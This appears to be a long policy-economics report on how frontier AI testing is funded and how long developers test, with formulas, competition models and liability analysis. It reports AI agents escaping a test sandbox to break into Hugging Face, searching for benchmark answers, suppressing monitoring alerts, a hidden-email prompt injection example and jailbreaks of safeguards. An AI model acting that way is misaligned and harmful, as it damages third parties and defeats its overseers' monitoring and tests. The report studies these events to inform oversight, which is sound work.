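Taxpayers fund the government institutes. The American institute gets $10 million a year, which ABC News reported is about an eighth of the British institute's budget. That implies a British budget of about $80 million. At AVERI's cost per person, $10 million would pay for about 21 people. Government salaries may be lower, but the American institute also has to pay for computing out of the $10 million.

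Governments also pay private evaluators. METR lists Britain's AI Security Institute among its donors and earns a small part of its income from a contract with the European AI Office, which oversees general-purpose models for the European Union. METR advises the office on how to assess the risk that people lose control of AI systems. Epoch AI was a technical consultant to the same office in 2026, and earlier worked for Britain's Department for Science, Innovation and Technology. Neither group gives the value of these contracts, but METR's description suggests that its contract matters more for the link with a regulator than for the money.

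UK AISI argues that independent evaluations have more legitimacy because the evaluator has no conflict of interest, "including in choosing which risks to evaluate for". A government institute has no model to sell, but it answers to a government, and governments worry a great deal about security, as the British institute's change of name suggests. In the United States, an executive order of June 2026 dealt with testing models' hacking abilities before release, according to Founders Pledge, which advises donors. Security work suits the institutes because they can draw on secret intelligence. Official interest also extends beyond security. METR's European contract covers loss of control, which philanthropists were already funding.

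Founders Pledge notes that the British and American institutes rely on developers to grant them access voluntarily, so a large budget does not guarantee a test. More public money would not have helped when Anthropic declined to let the British institute test Mythos 5.1 before release.

### Companies that sell testing

Apollo Research began as a non-profit but announced in January 2026 that it was becoming a public benefit corporation, a company that may make a profit but also has a stated public purpose. Apollo Research (2026) gave growth as the main reason, since demand for its research and evaluations was rising quickly and it expected to struggle to meet that demand as a non-profit. The new company bought the intellectual property it needed from the non-profit at a price based on an outside firm's valuation. Apollo says the money left in the non-profit will go to the same mission, for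 instance by supporting the wider field of evaluation.

The change gave Apollo access to investors. The venture firm 50Y led its first round, which funds a product business separate from the research. Apollo Research's *From Research to Product* describes the product, Watcher, as a tool that monitors coding agents. Philanthropy still covers part of the research and the work on governance. Apollo can therefore draw on developers' fees, investors, product sales and donors, a wider mix than METR has, but it must eventually give its investors a return. To protect its mission, Apollo reserved one of its three board seats for a director who is independent of the company and its funders and may put that mission ahead of other considerations.

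Apollo's interests can overlap. In September 2026 it attacked one of OpenAI's monitoring systems to find weaknesses, after a similar pilot with Anthropic. At the time, Apollo was also building its own monitor. Testing monitors and building them require much of the same knowledge, which is partly why the business makes sense, but a developer might wonder whether Apollo was acting as an evaluator or a supplier.

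Apollo has since shifted from attacking monitors from outside to working inside developers. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a team of six who will spend four months at OpenAI, looking for signs that models try to subvert their own alignment or that of their successors. That is two person-years of work, which would cost about $930,000 at AVERI's cost per head, roughly ninety times the estimate above for the tokens used to measure one time horizon. If embedded assessments become normal, the question of who pays will mostly be about wages, and free tokens will cover little of the cost.

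Other firms sell related services. *The case for AGI safety products*, an essay from Apollo Research, lists several:

- Irregular builds evaluations and products where AI meets computer security.
- Gray Swan combines red-teaming with computer security.
- Goodfire makes tools for interpretability, the study of what goes on inside a model.
- The AI Underwriting Company, AVERI's donor, sets standards and insures against AI risks.

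Two of the four work on security, probably because banks and software companies already pay people to attack their systems. A firm that tests models for hacking skills can offer these customers much the same expertise. A test for scheming has fewer natural buyers. Apollo's product has a clearer market, since companies that use coding agents have an obvious reason to want to know what the agents are doing. Commercial funding will go to the risks that somebody wants to pay to reduce, so there may be none for risks that fall on people other than the buyer.

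Goodfire is also one of the four assessors that OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* names, along with METR, Apollo Research and Transluce. Its findings are mainly for OpenAI's researchers, who will use them to make their models safer, although Goodfire will publish some of what it learns. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, thinks this looks a lot like contract work. He also relays a report by The Information that OpenAI considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion, and that Goodfire turned it down. The price would have been about seventy times what METR raised in its best six months. Philanthropists can't match a developer's offer of that size if an evaluator with valuable technology decides to sell.

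Established consultancies have also started to take part. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) names METR, SecureBio and the consulting firm Accenture as its evaluators, and mentions early discussions with Hugging Face and others. Anthropic wants its evaluators to hold no equity in the company and not to depend on it financially or operationally. Accenture should find financial independence easy, because it is so large that no single AI company is likely to account for much of its revenue. A young firm that relies mainly on a handful of frontier developers could be severely harmed by losing one of them.

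Non-profits sell their services too. Epoch AI developed FrontierMath, a mathematics test, with OpenAI and audited its data for the company in 2026. It has also evaluated models for Google DeepMind and xAI. It aims to charge at least as much as an industry consultant would, so that donors' money doesn't subsidise its partners, and it puts any profit into its public research. When choosing projects, it considers whether it can publish the work and will have full editorial independence. It makes exceptions on publication, for example when it advises governments on sensitive topics.

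FrontierMath also shows how hard it can be to separate testing from development. The public can use a good mathematics test to learn what models can do, and a developer can use it to find where its next model needs to improve. Epoch AI accepts that many of its projects may help to advance AI, and says it chooses them because they improve public understanding. A developer that pays for such a project may instead value it for helping to improve its models.

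METR, Transluce, Epoch AI and Apollo Research differ in whether they take developers' money, but all four have received something of value from the companies whose models they study. The table leaves out Transluce and includes AVERI, which studies audits but does not test models.

| Evaluator | Legal form | Main funders | Money or credits from developers |
|---|---|---|---|
| METR | Non-profit | Many donors, with about $71 million in commitments in 2026 | No money, but free tokens |
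| Epoch AI | Non-profit | Coefficient Giving | Fees for some projects |
| AVERI | Non-profit | Coefficient Giving, Halcyon Futures and other donors | Gifts from individual employees, not executives |
| Apollo Research | Public benefit corporation | Customers, investors and some philanthropy | Fees, but no grants or investment from companies it tests |
| Irregular | Commercial firm | Sales of evaluations and security products | Terms not public |
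| UK AISI | Government institute | British taxpayers, about $80 million a year | Voluntary access to models |
| CAISI, now CAISSI (United States) | Government institute | American taxpayers, $10 million a year | Voluntary access to models |

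## How much testing would a developer choose on its own?

Developers pay for most testing and control access to their unreleased models, so the amount of testing depends largely on what they gain from it. One gain is that fixing a problem early costs less than fixing it late. A late discovery disrupted OpenAI's work in 2026, when its agents broke into Hugging Face during a test. For two weeks, OpenAI paused reinforcement learning (the stage of training in which a model learns by trial and reward) on the models it planned to release next. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describes "great cost and delays" to research. OpenAI also estimates that its new monitoring needs about 20 percent as much computing as the work it monitors.

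A developer has its own reasons to test, because a flaw that reaches the public can bring lawsuits and drive customers away. Tests can also help sell a product by showing what it can do. When OpenAI tested its Astra model for hacking skills, it learned about the model's commercial potential as well as its dangers. Fortune (2026) reported that the company regards cyber-defence sales as a critical source of revenue. A good safety record may also keep worried staff from leaving and regulators from stepping in. One prediction among the comments in *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a survey of 272 experts, is that developers will want to avoid "an AI Three Mile Island" because of the backlash. Another is that market pressure will outweigh such concerns, and firms will release models even when they know that serious harm is probable.

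For a large developer, the main drawback of testing is lost time. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* warns that a company that delays a release for more testing risks losing market share to less cautious competitors. It adds that many possible harms fall on third parties, which weakens a company's reason to prevent them.

### The best length for a test

A short calculation shows how these gains and costs combine. Let p be the chance that a new model has a serious flaw. If it does, let 1 − e^(−λt) be the chance that t weeks of testing find it. The number λ (lambda) measures how good the testing is. With λ = 0.5, testers have a 39 percent chance of finding the flaw in one week, 63 percent in two and 86 percent in four. Let L be the loss that the developer avoids by finding the flaw before release, after paying for the repair. Let w be the cost of a week, including both the fee and the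 profit lost to delay. The expected net gain from t weeks of testing is

G(t) = pL(1 − e^(−λt)) − wt.

To find the best length, take the rate at which this gain changes with time:

G′(t) = pλL e^(−λt) − w.

The first term is what a little more testing yields. It shrinks as t grows, because the longer the testers have searched, the less likely it is that a flaw remains for them to find. The developer should go on until it equals w, the cost of the extra time. Setting pλL e^(−λt) = w and taking logarithms gives

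t* = (1/λ) ln(pλL/w).

If pλL is smaller than w, the logarithm is negative. Even the first day of testing then costs more than it is worth, so the best length is zero.

Suppose, using invented numbers, that p = 0.05, λ = 0.5 and w = $5 million, and that the flaw would cost the developer $400 million. Then pλL is $10 million, or twice w, and the developer's best testing length is t* = ln(2)/0.5, or about 1.4 weeks. If the flaw would cost everyone together $4 billion, mostly in external harm, the ratio pλL/w rises to 20 and the best length for society is about 6.0 weeks.

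| Invented case | L | w | Best length | Chance of finding the flaw |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Developer's own losses | $400 million | $5 million | 1.4 weeks | 50% |
| Everyone's losses | $4 billion | $5 million | 6.0 weeks | 95% |
| Developer's own losses, in a race | $400 million | $10 million | 0 | 0 |

The longer test would cut the chance of releasing a flawed model from 2.5 percent to 0.25 percent. Compared with the shorter test, it would leave the developer about $14 million worse off but society as a whole, including the developer, about $67 million better off. Outsiders would therefore gain from paying the developer to run the longer test, if they could organise to do so.

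The developer would test for 4.6 weeks less than is best for society. This gap equals (1/λ) ln(10), because society's loss is ten times the developer's. It doesn't depend on p or w, as long as the developer would do some testing. If a flaw seems more likely, the developer will test for longer, but the best testing time for society rises by the same amount.

In the last row, competition doubles the developer's cost per week of delay, and the developer no longer delays its release at all. Society's cost rises much less, because most of the developer's loss is sales that a rival gains. Even if society's cost also doubled, the best delay for society would still be 4.6 weeks.

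Real delays could easily cost more than $5 million a week. In the earlier example, each week of delay cost a company with yearly sales of $10 billion about $19 million in sales. If all of that were profit lost for good, L would have to exceed about $770 million for any delay to be worthwhile.

A developer with better tests won't necessarily test for longer. If λ doubles to 1, the developer still tests for 1.4 weeks but has a 75 percent chance of finding the flaw. If λ halves to 0.25, it doesn't test at all. This matters because models are becoming too capable for existing tests to measure. METR (2026) ran Claude Mythos 5 on 38 of its hardest software tasks and could not put an upper limit on the model's abilities. Chris Canal, who runs the evaluation company EquiStamp, told Axios (*The people testing AI for danger can't keep up*) that a harder hacking test would need unpublished software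 flaws, which sell for $50,000 to $100,000 each. A developer might respond to weaker tests by spending less time on them, even as its models become more dangerous.

### What the formula leaves out

The formula counts only the weeks that testing delays a release. Tests on snapshots during training add little delay, so a developer whose best delay is zero weeks might still run many of them, but it wouldn't hold a release for the results of a slow one.

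Users also lose when a useful model arrives late. If each week of delay cost them $15 million on top of the developer's $5 million, the best length of testing for society would fall from 6.0 weeks to 3.2. That is still more than twice what the developer would choose on its own, but if users lost enough from delay, the best length for society could match the developer's choice or be shorter.

Some alarms are false. Suppose each week of testing has a 10 percent chance of producing a false alarm, which the developer spends $20 million investigating. This adds an average of $2 million to the weekly cost and halves the amount of testing the developer would choose on its own, to 0.7 weeks.

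A finding has no value if nobody acts on it. If managers fixed only half of the flaws testers found, the developer would gain half as much from testing, and in the example it would do best not to test at all. Managers who expect to release a model whatever the result have no financial reason to pay for a test, except perhaps to say they ran one.

The formula also treats testing as a steady search, whereas an uplift study produces nothing for weeks and then a result all at once.

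### How competition changes the choice

In the example, competition affects only the cost of delay, but it can also make safety more valuable. *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (Tsoy, 2026) shows when this happens. The paper is about investment in safety training, such as collecting more data, rather than evaluation. The decision about testing is similar because the developer is also investing now to have fewer accidents later.

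Tsoy's model has one AI provider and several firms that build products on its AI, such as travel agencies whose chatbots sometimes give customers bad legal advice. The provider first chooses how much to invest in safety. Each firm then bargains with the provider over a fee, decides whether to add safety training of its own, and chooses how much to sell. Accidents harm the firms through fines or a damaged reputation. They don't harm the provider directly, but it can charge more for a safer model.

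A firm's cost per unit sold is a + b/s^β. Here s is the amount of safety data behind its product, b is the cost of accidents that more data could prevent, and β measures how quickly data prevents them. Let A be the profit that a firm loses when its unit cost rises by one, and d the price of a data point. The firm then minimises Ab/s^β + ds, and the best amount is

s = (βbA/d)^(1/(1+β)).

A firm with fewer accidents has lower costs, so it can take sales from its competitors. The firm counts those sales as a gain, but the industry as a whole gains much less because the competitors lose them. Each firm therefore invests more than would maximise the joint profit of all the firms and the provider.

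For three firms whose products are fairly close substitutes (0.5 on the paper's scale from 0 to 1), and with β equal to 1, Tsoy's formulas give a value of A that is 1.67 times the one that would maximise joint profit. Because s grows with the square root of A, each firm has about 29 percent more safety data than would maximise joint profit. This holds when the firms, rather than the provider, supply the last of the data.

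But adding competitors does not always make products safer. In the same example, moving from two firms to three lowers each firm's safety data by about 7 percent, because each firm has fewer sales to protect. The three firms' safety data is then about 9 percent below the level best for firms and consumers together, even before counting any harm to consumers from accidents.

The provider has a weaker incentive to invest than the firms do, because its investment helps all of them but it recovers only part of the benefit in fees. If it has half of the bargaining power and charges by subscription, and its data loses value at a moderate rate when transferred to the firms' tasks (ρ = 0.5 in the paper), it supplies only a quarter of the data that would maximise the industry's profit. The firms would pay for more as a group, but each negotiates separately. Frontier developers are in the provider's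 position in the AI industry, so the paper gives little reason to think that competition among their customers will make the developers test enough.

Tsoy's results depend on the assumptions that all the firms are alike, that AI doesn't let any of them drive the others out of business, and that accidents become steadily rarer as safety data grows. The paper excludes catastrophes, which are the main subject of frontier safety tests. In an extension with several providers, investment stays the same and only the fees fall, because customers find it costly to switch. The extension also assumes that no provider gains by releasing its model first.

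*Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) focuses on that last incentive. In its model, several developers choose how much of their computing power to devote to making AI more capable. Reaching more capable AI early improves a developer's odds of winning a commercial prize. But faster research leaves less time to learn about safety, and a catastrophe at any one company would wipe out the value of all of them. With N developers, each takes into account only 1/N of the danger its own speed creates.

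A developer slows down only if an extra month reduces the accumulated danger by more than a certain hurdle. For companies acting under a common rule, the hurdle is r, the monthly rate at which they discount future profit. For a company in a race, it is

Nr + κ(N − 1)π,

where κ measures how much a head start matters and π is the prize's share of the industry's value. Gan sets N = 3, r = 0.25 percent, κ = 0.075 and π = 0.5. The hurdle in a race is then 8.3 percent, 33 times the hurdle under a common rule. In terms of the testing formula, the prize raises w, and the shared danger lowers the part of L that the developer counts.

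Gan measures the time from AI that automates machine-learning engineering to AI that surpasses human scientists in every field.

| Gan's scenario | Time taken | Chance of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|
| Common rule for all developers | 69 months | 6% |
| Two developers racing | 28 months | 53% |
| Three developers racing | 18 months | 75% |
| Four or five developers racing | 15 months | 81% |

These figures are illustrations, not forecasts. Gan takes the 75 percent and the 18 months from another group's scenario, then sets κ so that three developers race at exactly that speed. For the table, Gan also assumes that the total danger at a given speed doesn't depend on the number of developers. If each new developer adds danger of its own, developers may slow down as more join, but total risk still rises in the cases Gan calculates.

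In Gan's model, developers also offset part of any improvement in safety by going faster. If safety research became 25 percent more productive and developers kept the same speed, the chance of catastrophe would fall from 75 to 63 percent. Because racing developers speed up in response, it would fall only to 66 percent. A cheaper or better evaluation could have a similar effect if it reassured developers enough to release sooner.

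The two models give different results for competition because they describe different kinds of it. In Tsoy's model, firms compete to sell a product and pay for its accidents, while in Gan's, developers compete to be first and share the damage. Frontier developers face some of both pressures, but the pressure to be first seems stronger for the gravest risks, since customers can't easily switch companies after a catastrophe.

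In the simple laboratory race reported in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026), people behaved much as Gan's model would suggest. Participants responded to what their opponent had just done, and those who were behind were more likely to choose unsafe development. If companies behave the same way, the developer that is behind is the most tempted to shorten its tests.

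*Cooperating against Catastrophe* (2026) models companies that have agreed to slow AI development but can see only each other's released products. The longer the delay between an internal advance and its release, the larger the lead a cheating company can build before its rival responds. Long testing periods could therefore make such an agreement harder to keep, unless outsiders can also see what companies are using internally.

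### How long tests last in practice

People outside the companies don't know p, L or w, so they can't use the formula to predict the right length of testing for any real model. But evaluators sometimes report how much time they had. *Pre-Deployment Safety Testing Timelines for Frontier AI Models*, by miclchen, collects reports from 2025 and early 2026, and METR gives later figures in its summaries for Claude Mythos 5.1 and Claude Opus 5.5.

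| Model | Release | Evaluator | Reported time |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | METR | 3 weeks |
| GPT-5.1-Codex-Max | November 2025 | METR | 2 weeks |
| GPT-5.5 | April 2026 | SecureBio | 8 days |
| Claude Mythos 5.1 | September 2026 | METR | 10 business days |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | September 2026 | METR | 10 business days |

Tests may be getting shorter, but these figures are too few and too different to establish a trend. The clearest comparison is METR's testing time with OpenAI, which fell from three weeks to two within 2025. The other rows are harder to compare because SecureBio studies biology and the last two rows concern another developer. In July 2026, some testers told Axios that they now had days instead of weeks, and that they often shared a single connection to the model with other testers and quickly reached its usage limit.

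The time left to act on a test's results matters too. METR received its first version of GPT-5 on 10 July 2025 and gave OpenAI preliminary results on 1 August. OpenAI released the model six days later, on 7 August. That is enough time to adjust a filter, but probably not to retrain a model and test it again.

Some developers have made up for short tests with better access, which raises λ. For GPT-5.6 Sol in June 2026, OpenAI gave METR (2026) the final version, another version it called "railfree", and the model's raw reasoning. For Mythos 5.1, Anthropic provided scores on 212 benchmarks, answers to a questionnaire and an interview with a staff member. METR relied mainly on this information and supplemented it with its own tests. Ten days with this kind of material may be worth more than three weeks without it, although METR then has to trust what the developer supplies.

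Testing can also start earlier. METR (2026) tested an early snapshot of Claude Mythos 5.2, recorded its observations on 23 September and published them nearly seven weeks later, on 9 November. A developer that gives early access loses less time at the end, so w is lower. But the tested version may differ from the one the public gets.

Last-minute testing can leave the same problem. In April 2026, the UK institute found a universal jailbreak for GPT-5.5's safeguards against misuse in hacking in only six hours of expert work. Transformer's *GPT-5.5 and the broken state of government evals* (2026) reports that OpenAI said it had fixed the problem and that its own outside testers had confirmed the fix. The institute could not properly test the final version before release. Its finding evidently led to changes, but the public has only OpenAI's word that they worked. In the formula's terms, OpenAI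 paid for the search and the repair but declined to delay the release further so the institute could check the result.

Developers may have kept the tests short largely to avoid delay, or they may have already learned most of what they needed from months of internal tests. The published figures cover only outsiders' time, so they can't show which explanation is right. Lawrence Chan, formerly of METR, told Axios that the tests are short and access is poor because the arrangement is voluntary: "you have to stay on their good side."

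### When governments want the model first

A developer may withhold a model from one government's testers because another government asked it to. On 22 September 2026, Anthropic released Claude Opus 5.5 and OpenAI released GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna. *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* (Kelly, 2026) cites a Politico report that the White House had asked both companies not to share the models with the UK institute until American authorities had tested them. An American official told Politico that this had been the policy for every new frontier model. If so, that policy may also explain why Anthropic withheld Mythos 5.1 from the institute earlier that month.

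The Straits Times' *US reverses course on Britain's testing of AI models* (2026) relays an 11 October Telegraph report that the administration had dropped the request, so American developers could again give the British government early access.

Governments have also influenced who gets a model after it is tested. *The Trump administration is now dictating access to frontier AI models* (2026), a CNBC report from July, says that the administration had asked OpenAI to restrict the release of GPT-5.6. A White House official told CNBC that the administration does not approve private companies' releases. Even an informal request affects a company's decision, because a company that ignores it may lose government contracts or goodwill.

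### When a result delays a release

OpenAI's Astra is the clearest recent case of a developer delaying a model because of its own tests. On 7 August 2026, OpenAI announced that it could not rule out that Astra had "critical" hacking abilities, the top level in its safety policy. OpenAI paused internal work that did not meet stricter security rules and expanded its testing, according to Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026). A few days later, Axios' *OpenAI's Astra model delay spotlights AI scaling risks* (2026) called this possibly the first public example of a frontier developer slowing a model specifically because of hacking concerns.

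More testing confirmed the suspicion. OpenAI's *Path to Astra*, published on 1 September 2026, reports that Astra found previously unknown flaws in a well-protected browser and operating system and turned them into working attacks. OpenAI delayed the model's release and parts of its development while it improved the safeguards, and did not restart one large training run until 28 August. Astra refused 91.5 percent of requests in a set of hacking jailbreaks, compared with 59 percent for GPT-5.6 Sol. In another test, designed to tempt models into attacking the systems around them, GPT-5.6 Sol without its usual safeguards tried to do so in 56 percent of runs, and Astra never did.

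The formula can account for this. Before the first tests, OpenAI might have thought a serious flaw unlikely. An alarming result raises that probability, p. In the invented example, a rise from 5 to 50 percent lengthens the best private test from 1.4 weeks to 6.0, the same increase that would come from counting everyone's losses. The Hugging Face break-in had also just shown OpenAI that its own models could cause it expensive damage. In these circumstances, a developer would have reason to slow down even if it didn't care about outsiders, although OpenAI may well have cared.

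OpenAI also reduced lost sales by staging the release. It gave the most advanced hacking abilities to a small group of testers first, and planned wider access for defenders later and a general release with more safeguards. Staged release lowers w, because some customers can pay while testing continues. It works less well for flaws in the model's own behaviour, because the trusted customers would encounter them too. The launch report for GPT-6 Astra describes further precautions against such flaws, including a behavioural test that the model must pass before staff may use it.

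This last precaution addresses a limit of pre-release testing. Marius Hobbhahn, who runs Apollo Research, argued after the Hugging Face break-in that public release is no longer the important barrier, because a capable model with bad aims would do harm during training or internal tests. If so, adding weeks of testing before a release protects the public less than the formula implies, and the developer should do some of the testing before its own staff get the model.

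### What liability adds

Liability makes a developer pay for harm to others, which moves its L closer to society's. In the invented example, $3.6 billion of the harm is external. If the developer expects a 10 percent chance of having to pay for all of it, its own L rises from $400 million to $760 million, and the best test length for the developer rises from 1.4 weeks to 2.7. If it were certain to pay, that length would rise to the full 6.0 weeks. Insurance would weaken the effect unless the premium depended on how well the company tests.

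California sued OpenAI on 16 November 2026. According to the Los Angeles Times, the state alleges that OpenAI endangered the public by building AI without safeguards, and that the attack on Hugging Face was a foreseeable result. No court has yet decided whether OpenAI is liable, but the suit alone gives other developers a reason to raise their estimate of L. Transformer reports that Florida sent OpenAI criminal subpoenas after a man used ChatGPT to plan a mass shooting at a university.

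The Hugging Face case is unusually well suited to a lawsuit because investigators could trace the damage to one company's agents. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* points out that companies have less reason to prevent harm that is spread over many people, appears late or is hard to trace. A victim of a new weapon might never learn which AI model helped make it. A company also can't pay more than it owns, so a developer worth $100 billion has no more financial reason to prevent $1 trillion of damage than to prevent $100 billion.

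The effect of liability on safety investment also depends on whether the liability is new or only moved from one company to another. In an extension of Tsoy's model, when a regulator moves some existing liability from the firms that use an AI model to its provider, investment in safety doesn't change, because the provider passes the cost on through higher fees. New liability encourages investment by making each accident more expensive, but it also shrinks the market, which leaves companies with less to protect. Investment rises if safety work can prevent most of the new costs. Hugging Face was not a party to OpenAI's test and had no fee to renegotiate over it, so making OpenAI pay for such damage would be closer to new liability.

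Liability can also discourage testing when it depends on whether the harm was foreseeable. A developer whose own tests had found the danger would struggle to convince a court that it could not have known, while a rival that never ran the test might have an easier defence. The rival would then benefit from not testing, unless courts treated a failure to test as a fault in itself.

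## Who else gains from a test, and who is harmed when testing goes wrong?

Suppose an outside evaluator tests a new model as an office assistant and publishes the result. In 3 of every 100 attempts, an instruction hidden in an email gets the model to send confidential files to a stranger. The developer will want to fix this, but many other people can use the finding.

If a test reveals a risk, an ordinary user can keep the assistant away from their inbox, and a law firm that builds on the model can have a person approve each outgoing file or switch to another model. Firms also need to know when a model refuses too much. After OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July 2026, the company's security team tried to analyse the attack with commercial frontier models, but the providers' safeguards blocked the requests. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) describes the team's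 switch to GLM-5.2, an open-weight model that it could run on its own machines. A published test of how models handle such requests might have helped the team choose a suitable model from the start.

When one developer discloses a fault, rivals can check their own models for it. *The Hugging Face hack is now a PR crisis* (Forlini, 2026) reports that Anthropic did this after the break-in and found that its models had done similar things. Anthropic knew what to look for from OpenAI's disclosure, so it paid only for the search.

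Governments can use test results to warn the public, choose what to buy or start an investigation. According to *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack* (Boone, 2026), the state's lawsuit cites OpenAI's own report that agents working inside the company could suppress monitoring alerts. The public gains when a state can act on such a report, but a developer that expects a lawsuit to cite its findings has less reason to publish them.

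An insurer's main worry may be that one flaw leads to many claims at once. Trium Cyber's *When an AI model went rogue*, an insurer's comment on the break-in, calls this "risk accumulation". If a thousand insured law firms use the same assistant, the email flaw could hit all of them in the same week. Researchers can reuse the test, or study why the trick works on some models but not others.

The law firm's clients may never use AI or hear about the test, but they benefit if the firm acts on the results, because the files are about them. Brundage and colleagues point out that people outside the companies bear much of the risk from frontier AI and can do little to examine it.

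### Why the beneficiaries pay so little

A published result is a public good, so each beneficiary can wait for someone else to pay. Suppose a security test costs $400,000 and would save each of 100 banks $20,000. The total benefit is $2 million, five times the cost. If the banks split the cost equally, each pays $4,000 and comes out $16,000 ahead.

| Invented case | Net gain of a bank that pays | Net gain of a bank that doesn't |
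|---|---|---|
| All 100 banks pay | $16,000 | – |
| 99 banks pay | $15,960 | $20,000 |
| 10 banks pay | −$20,000 | $20,000 |
| One bank pays | −$380,000 | $20,000 |
| Nobody pays, so there is no test | – | $0 |

A bank does better by staying out if it expects the others to pay, and it would lose money by joining if fewer than 19 others paid. If all the banks reason like this, each gives up a gain of $16,000 to avoid paying $4,000.

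The outcome changes if one bank has much more at stake. A bank that would save $600,000 would gain even if it paid for the whole test itself, and the other 99 would get the result for free. Developers and large governments are often in that position, which helps to explain why they fund so much testing. But whoever pays will choose the test it needs, and may keep the results private. Axios reports that Cisco, for instance, built an internal benchmark for its security models because it had no better way to measure them.

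Members of the public have even less reason to pay individually. In the earlier invented example of private and social value, the longer test would leave outsiders about $81 million better off, or 27 cents each if spread over 300 million people. Collecting each payment would probably cost more than that. A levy could avoid this problem, but a group that had raised the money would still need the developer's permission to test an unreleased model.

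### Flaws that outsiders found

Some of the best-documented cases come from the British and American government institutes. In September 2025, OpenAI described two security flaws that the American institute had found in ChatGPT Agent, a product that operates a computer for its user. Together, the flaws could have let an attacker take over a session and impersonate the user on other websites. OpenAI fixed them within one business day. The product was already on sale, so the test protected existing customers.

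Anthropic also reported that month that, before deployment, it had let both institutes attack early versions of the filters that guard its models against misuse. They found a universal jailbreak, and Anthropic redesigned part of the system instead of blocking only that attack. In 2026, the British institute took six hours to develop a jailbreak of GPT-5.5, which also led to changes before release, though the institute could not properly check those changes.

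These cases show that outsiders can find serious flaws that a well-funded developer has missed, and that developers act on them. They don't show what the testing was worth, because nobody knows how likely any of these flaws was to be exploited before the developer would have found it on its own. If an exploited flaw would have cost users $100 million, the test that found it was worth $20 million if the chance of that was 20 percent, but only $1 million if the chance was 1 percent.

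The published cases are also a biased sample. Developers wrote most of the accounts, and a company has more reason to describe a flaw it fixed in a day than one it decided not to fix. Adding up the known successes would leave out undisclosed flaws and the value of tests that correctly found nothing wrong.

### Duplicated tests and shared results

Several groups may pay to learn the same thing. Hugging Face gives the example of a developer, an academic group, an audit organisation and a journalist who all test overlapping models on overlapping benchmarks. Most evaluators publish a single score rather than the record of each attempt, so the next group has little to build on. If four groups each spend $9,500 to run the same model through PaperBench, the total is $38,000. If the first group shared its full records, the other three could spend their combined $28,500 on something new.

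The EvalEval Coalition, a group of evaluation researchers, proposes a common format for test results called Every Eval Ever. Its software converts the logs of popular testing tools to this format, so evaluators don't have to fill in new forms, and they can deposit their results in a public collection. Hugging Face argues that using each expensive result just twice would save more money than all the known ways of shortening tests combined.

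It is hard to tell from the coalition's own data how large the saving would be. *Evaluation Cards* (Reuel, Chim and colleagues, 2026) analysed about 102,000 results from this collection, covering 30 organisations. For 98.2 percent of model-benchmark pairs, only one party had reported a result. Groups may still be repeating each other's tests without publishing the results, but the public record does not show how often.

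Some repetition is also worth paying for, because a second run can expose an error in the first. If the four PaperBench groups pooled the records of independent runs, they would also halve the error due to chance. Repetition is wasteful mainly when testers keep the details private. In 181 cases, more than one organisation had reported the same measurement, and in 94 of them the scores differed by more than the researchers' threshold of 5 percent. Readers often can't tell why, because 96.5 percent of all the measurements lacked at least one basic setting needed to repeat the test, such as the limit on the length of the model's output.

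Testers have good reasons to keep some details private. Amin Karbasi, Cisco's chief AI scientist, told Axios that if every model scores 95 percent on a benchmark, companies may be training on it. Models can also search for the answers themselves. OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face to look for solutions to ExploitGym, the hacking test they were taking. A central store of complete test records would be an obvious target for similar attempts.

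Other records are dangerous or commercially sensitive. The full log of a successful hacking run is also instructions for an attack, and competitors could learn from it how a developer's models behave without their safeguards. Brundage and colleagues suggest publishing a summary or redacted version and giving the full report to the company's board, its executives and sometimes regulators. An evaluator can charge for a report that it doesn't publish, so secrecy reduces free-riding, but it keeps the result from most of the people who could have used it.

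### The Hugging Face break-in

The tests that led to the break-in were meant to measure how well two OpenAI models could hack, GPT-5.6 Sol and an internal prototype that OpenAI never planned to release. OpenAI had switched off some safeguards, as is usual in such tests, and relied on a sandbox to contain the agents. The agents escaped and compromised part of Hugging Face's infrastructure between 11 and 13 July 2026. Hugging Face stopped the intrusion and disclosed it on 16 July without knowing who was responsible. OpenAI noticed suspicious activity on its own side three days later.

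OpenAI had earlier warnings. Its technical report describes an alert on 27 June, after which on-call staff advised that the test could continue. On 5 July, OpenAI took a compromised internal service offline. It restarted its hacking tests on 7 July, and agents reached the internet the next day. OpenAI would have lost some research time by pausing longer, but much of the harm from continuing fell on a company that had no say in the decision.

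Hugging Face had to close the holes, replace credentials and bring in outside forensic specialists. It also advised its users to replace their access tokens. Red Sky Alliance's *Rebuilding Hugging Face* reports that the company rebuilt about a third of its infrastructure. The agents had left harmless test code all over its systems, and staff rebuilt any system where they could not be sure the code was harmless. There is no public figure for the total cost. The agents also used four accounts on other services, whose owners had nothing to do with the test either.

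OpenAI's costs are better known. By early August, it had used 3 million hours of computing on specialised chips to investigate the incident and had searched more than 7 billion log entries. Experts told Forlini that this much computing was worth between $4 million and $15 million. OpenAI may have taken it from its existing research budget, in which case the cost was the research it gave up. OpenAI reports that the incident didn't affect its own customers' data or how its products worked.

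Hugging Face's chief executive, Clément Delangue, asked OpenAI to publish the agents' records and to commit $100 million of computing power to help the Hugging Face community build defences. OpenAI had not publicly agreed to either request by late July, according to The Next Web's *Hugging Face is billing OpenAI $100mn for hacking it*. A few days later, Delangue spoke of "good conversations" with the company (Novak, 2026, *Hugging Face Doesn't Want to Sue OpenAI. It Does Want $100 Million*). The sum is at least six times the estimated cost of OpenAI's investigation. It looks more like a contribution to a public good than damages, since it would fund defences that many people could use rather than Hugging Face's repairs.

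The Next Web also reports a dispute over whether the incident was a new kind of autonomous attack or the result of a badly configured test. The answer may affect what OpenAI legally owes, but Hugging Face's repair bill is the same either way.

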